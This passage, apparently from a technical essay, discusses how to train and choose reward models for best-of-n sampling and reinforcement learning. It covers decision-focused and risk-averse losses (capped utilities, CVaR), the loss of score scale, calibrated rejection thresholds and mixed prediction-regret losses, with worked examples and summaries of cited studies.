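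The gold model was an answer-only judge from the same family, so it may have shared the preferences of the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, the answer-only policies won 42, or 52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%. In one setting, 94% of the stories from an answer-only policy began with the same line, which few readers would consider good creative writing. The study is good evidence that agreement on old stories can fail to predict results with a fixed evaluator. It doesn't establish which judges lead to stories that people prefer, and it doesn't test best-of-n.

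### Choosing a reward model for each use

For best-of-n, a developer should normally prefer a more accurate reward model, especially when the difference is large. When models have similar accuracy, it is easy to compare the gold scores of the outputs that each one selects from the same candidates. With 500 prompts and 16 candidates per prompt, this takes 8,000 gold scores, which can be reused to test any number of reward models. The test should use as many candidates per prompt as the final system, since errors among the highest-scored outputs may only appear when n is large.

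For reinforcement learning, accuracy works better as a minimum requirement for reward models than as a way to rank them. A developer has more reason to check that the reward model shares a lineage with the policy, that its scores separate the policy's likely outputs, and that it still agrees with an outside measure on outputs from the trained policy. Short training runs with several versions of the reward model, including earlier ones, would test all three together. These runs take more compute than a benchmark evaluation but much less than a full run with the wrong reward model.

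None of these experiments trained a reward model on a decision-focused loss, so a weak link between accuracy and results isn't evidence that such a loss would do better. Several of the failures have other remedies. New ratings of the trained policy's outputs would correct errors on outputs that used to be rare, and starting from the right language model would address the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. A loss based on the regret of the top choice wouldn't fix the slow training caused by small gaps. Even the harm-aware measure, which takes the policy into account, predicted training results poorly. A loss that fully accounted for training would have to depend on the starting policy, the optimisation algorithm and the length of the run, so a reward model fitted to one training run might be a poor choice for the next.

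## Whether one reward model can be both decision-focused and risk-averse

One reward model can be both decision-focused and risk-averse. Its training can concentrate on errors that change which output is chosen, and its choices can still avoid outputs that fail some people badly. But the risk aversion has to come from the target used in the loss, because a loss based on policy value depends only on the mean of an output's ratings.

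### Policy value depends only on means

The policy value, Σ pᵢ E[Rᵢ], is linear in the ratings. Here pᵢ is the chance that the system returns output i, and Rᵢ is the rating a randomly chosen person would give it. The reward model's scores affect this value only through pᵢ. So if two sets of ratings have the same mean for each output, every reward model has the same policy value, regret and expected gradient under both, even if the ratings are spread differently.

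In the earlier example, everyone rates output A 6, while 80% of people rate output B 10 and the rest rate it −5. B has the higher mean, at 7. If a reward model wrongly scored A above B, training on policy value would correct the mistake, and the system would start returning B, which one person in five rates −5.

SPO+ isn't linear in the ratings, so their spread can affect the loss, but it doesn't reliably make the reward model more cautious. In this example, the average SPO+ loss computed from individual ratings is lowest when B outscores A by 2 points.

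### Replacing the reward with a utility

A developer can make the same loss cautious by converting each rating r into a utility u(r) before training. The function u should be concave, meaning that each extra point of rating adds no more utility than the point before it. With u(r) = min(r, 6), A's mean utility is 6 and B's is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.8, so the system now returns A. The gradient of the softmax policy value keeps its form:

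∂U/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(u(rᵢ) − U)/τ, where U = Σ pᵢu(rᵢ).

One rating per output is enough for an unbiased gradient, because the loss still averages over people. But ratings have to be converted to utilities before they are averaged. Converting B's average rating of 7 gives a utility of 6, which only ties with A.

The cap determines how cautious the system is. The system chooses A at any cap below 8.75 and B at any cap above it. A cap of 6 also gives the same score to an output that everyone rates 6 and one that everyone rates 10, whereas the exponential utility that Dorka used would still score the second higher. Both functions require ratings on a meaningful scale.

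### Why CVaR needs more than new labels

No single function u can make a policy-value loss target CVaR. Suppose half of all people give outputs P and Q the same rating, k. The other half all give P a 4, but half of them give Q a 0 and the rest give it a 10.

| Shared rating k | Mean of P's worst half | Mean of Q's worst half | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | Q |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | P |

For any utility function u, the shared ratings add ½u(k) to each output's mean utility, so k can't affect which mean is higher. But k does affect CVaR, because it helps determine which ratings fall in the worst half. The medians also depend on k. In the first row, Q's median is 10 and the other output's is 4, while in the second row both are 1.

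A CVaR target needs a separate threshold ηᵢ for each output. Using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, training would maximise

Σ pᵢ E[ ηᵢ − max(0, ηᵢ − Rᵢ)/α ]

over the scores and the thresholds together. The best ηᵢ is the output's α-quantile, which one rating can't reveal. If a developer has one rating per output and lets each ηᵢ vary freely, the best ηᵢ equals that rating, and the objective turns back into mean reward.

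Repeated ratings help, but slowly. The table gives the average estimate of B's CVaR at 20%, whose true value is −5.

| Ratings of B | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 |
| 5 | −0.1 |
| 20 | −2.4 |
| 100 | −3.8 |

The estimates are too high because small samples often contain too few low ratings. A sample of five ratings has a 33% chance of containing no −5. A quantile reward model can instead learn from single ratings of many similar outputs, if people disagree about those outputs in similar ways.

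*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) targets the CVaR of regret, which is a different goal from the CVaR of reward. Suppose one output gets 1 from everyone, and another gets 0 from 20% of people and 10 from the rest. The first output is better on the worst fifth of ratings, which average 1 for it and 0 for the second. If regret compares each output with the one that the same person likes best, the second output is better on the worst fifth of regrets, which average 1 for it and 9 for the first. Targeting the CVaR of regret therefore protects people from missing much better outputs, but it can give up the protection from bad outputs that CVaR of reward provides.

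### How scores lose their scale

Many score functions lead to the same choice, so a decision-focused loss does little to push the scores toward the true rewards. If two candidates have true rewards of 6 and 7, scores of 0 and 1 give zero regret, and so do scores of −50 and 300.

The softmax policy value has a similar problem. Its gradient sums to zero over the candidates, because Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − V) = V − V = 0. If every score could change independently, training would never change their average. The gap between the best candidate and the rest would keep growing, since a wider lead always raises V. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) gives a more general account, in which the gradient of regret is the gradient of squared error after removing the parts that don't affect the decision.

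The lost scale matters when a system should sometimes refuse to return any candidate. Suppose the candidates for one prompt have true rewards of 6 and 7, and those for another have −3 and −2. Scores of 0 and 1 on both prompts give zero regret, but no threshold on these scores would make the system answer the first prompt and refuse the second.

A loss based on the choice can also leave errors in quantile estimates. If a model chooses the output with the higher 10% quantile and predicts 5 for B instead of −5, it still returns A, whose quantile is 6. The loss therefore wouldn't correct the error, and a developer who later used the estimate to judge how badly B can fail would be off by ten points.

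Calibration after training can repair some distortions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) fits two parameters on 1,024 labelled responses so that a decision model's output enters reinforcement learning on its own scale. But a correction based only on the score couldn't distinguish the two prompts above, because their scores are identical.

### Letting people reject every output

Bradley-Terry scores also lack a fixed zero. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, supply one by letting people reject all the responses they see. They fix the score of rejection at 0, and the chance that a person picks response i becomes

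exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

If two responses score 1 and 0, the model predicts that 21% of people will reject both. Adding 2 to each score lowers this to 3.5%, although the chance of preferring the first response to the second stays at 73%. The number of rejections in the data therefore determines the level of the scores. A positive score means that people would accept the response more often than they would reject it.

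A threshold of zero becomes less reliable as the system draws more outputs, because each draw is another chance for a bad output to get a positive score. Rho and Lee collect the scores of outputs for hard prompts, on which the language model rarely produces anything acceptable. If F(z) is the share of these scores at or below z, they choose the threshold t for N draws so that

F(t)ᴺ = F(0).

The system draws outputs in batches and stops when the best one passes a threshold. If none passes, it can decline to answer. If 97% of single draws on hard prompts score below zero, the threshold for 32 draws is at about the 99.9th percentile of single-draw scores.

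The experiment had a small language model continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Ordinary best-of-32 approved an output if its score was positive. The other two systems sampled at most two batches of 16 outputs.

| System | Approved outputs that were acceptable | Acceptable outputs approved | Unacceptable outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 54.1% |
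| Batches, adjusted threshold | 94.3% | 65.7% | 15.8% |
| Batches, threshold of zero | 87.0% | 95.4% | 54.0% |

The adjusted threshold cut wrongly approved outputs by 70%, from 210 to 63, but the system also rejected about a third of the acceptable ones. The paper describes 1,000 test prompts, but its counts add up to 2,000, so the percentages are safer to use. Stopping at a threshold of zero reduced the average running time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

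The results show why an absolute scale is useful, but the test was easy in one respect because Rho and Lee simulated the human choices and gave rejection the same value on every prompt. Real people would probably demand more from medical advice than from a poem. The score also depends only on how many people accept an output, not on how badly it fails the rest. If 80% accept B, its score is log 4, or 1.39, whether the other 20% rate it −1 or −5.

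Rho and Lee fit their reward model by likelihood, which is a prediction-focused loss. A model trained with a decision-focused loss could learn when to refuse if refusal were one of the candidates, with a fixed score of 0 and a true reward equal to the lowest acceptable quality. It would learn only that threshold, so a developer who changed the standard would have to retrain it.

### Adding a prediction term

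A mixed loss gives some weight to prediction error and the rest to regret. Even a small weight on regret can change which answer is returned. In the example with four answers of different lengths, least squares gave a slope of 0.1, which returned an answer with a reward of 2. If the loss is 98% mean squared error and 2% regret, it is 2.172 at that slope but 2.166 at a slope of −0.01, which returns the answer with a reward of 3. The average score still equals the average reward of 2.25. A small weight was enough here because mean squared error was almost the same at both slopes. A larger difference in error would need more weight on regret.

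*Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) develops this idea for models that predict a whole distribution. The decision-maker takes the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, and the decision loss is the resulting cost. No forecast can do better on this loss than the true distribution, but others can do equally well. For example, with the utility capped at 6, forecasting that everyone will give B a rating of 0 leads to the same choice as the correct forecast.

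They therefore add the energy score. For a forecast with independent draws Z and Z′ and an observed rating r, it is

E|Z − r| − ½E|Z − Z′|.

For B, this averages 2.4 with the correct forecast and 9.0 with the forecast of 0. As long as the energy score has some weight, the true distribution is the only forecast that minimises the mixed loss. The cost can also rise more than in proportion to how bad an outcome is, so the method can be both decision-focused and risk-averse.

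One test involved a wind farm that commits to supplying power six hours ahead and pays a penalty proportional to the square of any shortfall. The costly mistake is failing to forecast winds so strong that the turbines shut down. Such winds make up about 5% of observations. With 90% of the weight on the decision loss, a diffusion model's energy score improved by 12% and its decision loss by 11% in and near this range. Its overall decision loss hardly changed, and its forecasts became slightly worse for winds at which turbines run at full power. A second type of model improved consistently only with the largest shortfall penalty.

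In a frost-protection test, where freezing occurred in about 25% of observations, the decision loss barely improved. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the energy score already weights common events enough. Rare harmful outputs are more like the wind case, so the result there is encouraging. But Raeth and Ludwig's gradient is zero when the best action lies at the edge of the allowed range, and best-of-n is always at that edge because it puts all its weight on one candidate. A version for language would need a softmax choice or another smooth substitute.

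### When decision-focused fitting overwhelms the risk penalty

The fitted predictions can make a risk penalty in the decision ineffective. In *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict stock returns for a portfolio that maximises mean return minus λ times variance. When no stock could exceed a fifth of the portfolio, so that it had to hold at least five, models trained on squared error held an average of 6.1 stocks at λ = 0.1 and 7.5 at λ = 5. Models trained on regret held an average of 5.0 at every λ.

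The regret-trained models overestimated the returns of stocks they bought and underestimated the others, so the predicted differences outweighed the risk penalty. The true expected returns would minimise both losses, so the objective didn't require these errors. A reward model could fail in the same way. If training multiplies the predicted means by ten but leaves the spread estimates unchanged, a penalty of λ standard deviations has only a tenth of its intended effect.

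Adding squared error to the regret loss often helped. Lee and colleagues tried five weights on regret in eight combinations of dataset and λ. An intermediate weight gave the highest Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to volatility) in six combinations, and regret alone did best in the other two. But the best weight ranged from 0.25 to 1, and some mixtures did worse than squared error alone, so a developer would have to tune the weight on held-out decisions.

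Other studies support mixing. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) combines the gradients of the two losses and reports lower regret and more stable training on knapsack, budget and portfolio problems, although the method needs exact gradients of the decision loss. *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret* (2022) weights squared errors by regret and recommends adding ordinary squared error because many weights are zero. For example, the burn prompt would get no weight under the model that halves every score, so the weighted loss would not correct the halved scores on that prompt.

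### Robust decision losses

Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, build caution about prediction errors into SPO. Their decision-maker assumes that an adversary can shift the predictions by a total of up to λ. For rewards, this means choosing weights wᵢ on the candidates to maximise

Σ sᵢwᵢ − λ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ can be the square root of the sum of squared weights. If the system must return one candidate, its weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so every choice has the same penalty and the ranking doesn't change. If it can choose at random, scores of 7 for B and 6 for A with λ = 2 lead it to return B 69% of the time. The split would be the same if everyone rated B 7, so this penalty addresses estimation uncertainty and ignores rater disagreement. If each score could instead be off by its own amount uᵢ, the worst case would be sᵢ − uᵢ, which is the pessimism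 rule.

In a simulated network-flow problem, Caunhye and colleagues trained linear models on clean data and tested them on 100 datasets with corrupted inputs. The robust version of SPO+ had an average regret of 10.3, compared with 32.5 for ordinary SPO+. Doubling λ narrowed the gap, but the robust version still had lower regret on every dataset. They added large errors, up to five times the original value of an input. The test measured ordinary regret, so it shows better average decisions with bad inputs, not protection for a minority of raters.

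*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) combines the two aims in another way, by training a model end to end with a calibration step that controls CVaR and related risks. It doesn't concern reward models.

### The missing test on language

No published study appears to have varied both the loss and the criterion on the same language data. Chaudhary and colleagues changed the criterion to CVaR but kept a Bradley-Terry model of the reward. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) also changes the criterion, but it trains the language model directly on preferences, so there is no separate reward model to train with a decision-focused loss.

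A small experiment could fill the gap by training four reward models on the same outputs and individual ratings. Two models would use squared error and two would use the softmax value. In each pair, one model would be trained on raw ratings and the other on capped ratings. A new group of people would then rate the outputs each model selects, and the researchers would compare the models' mean ratings and mean capped ratings. The prompts would have to produce some outputs like B, which most people like and a few find very bad, because otherwise the two criteria would seldom disagree.
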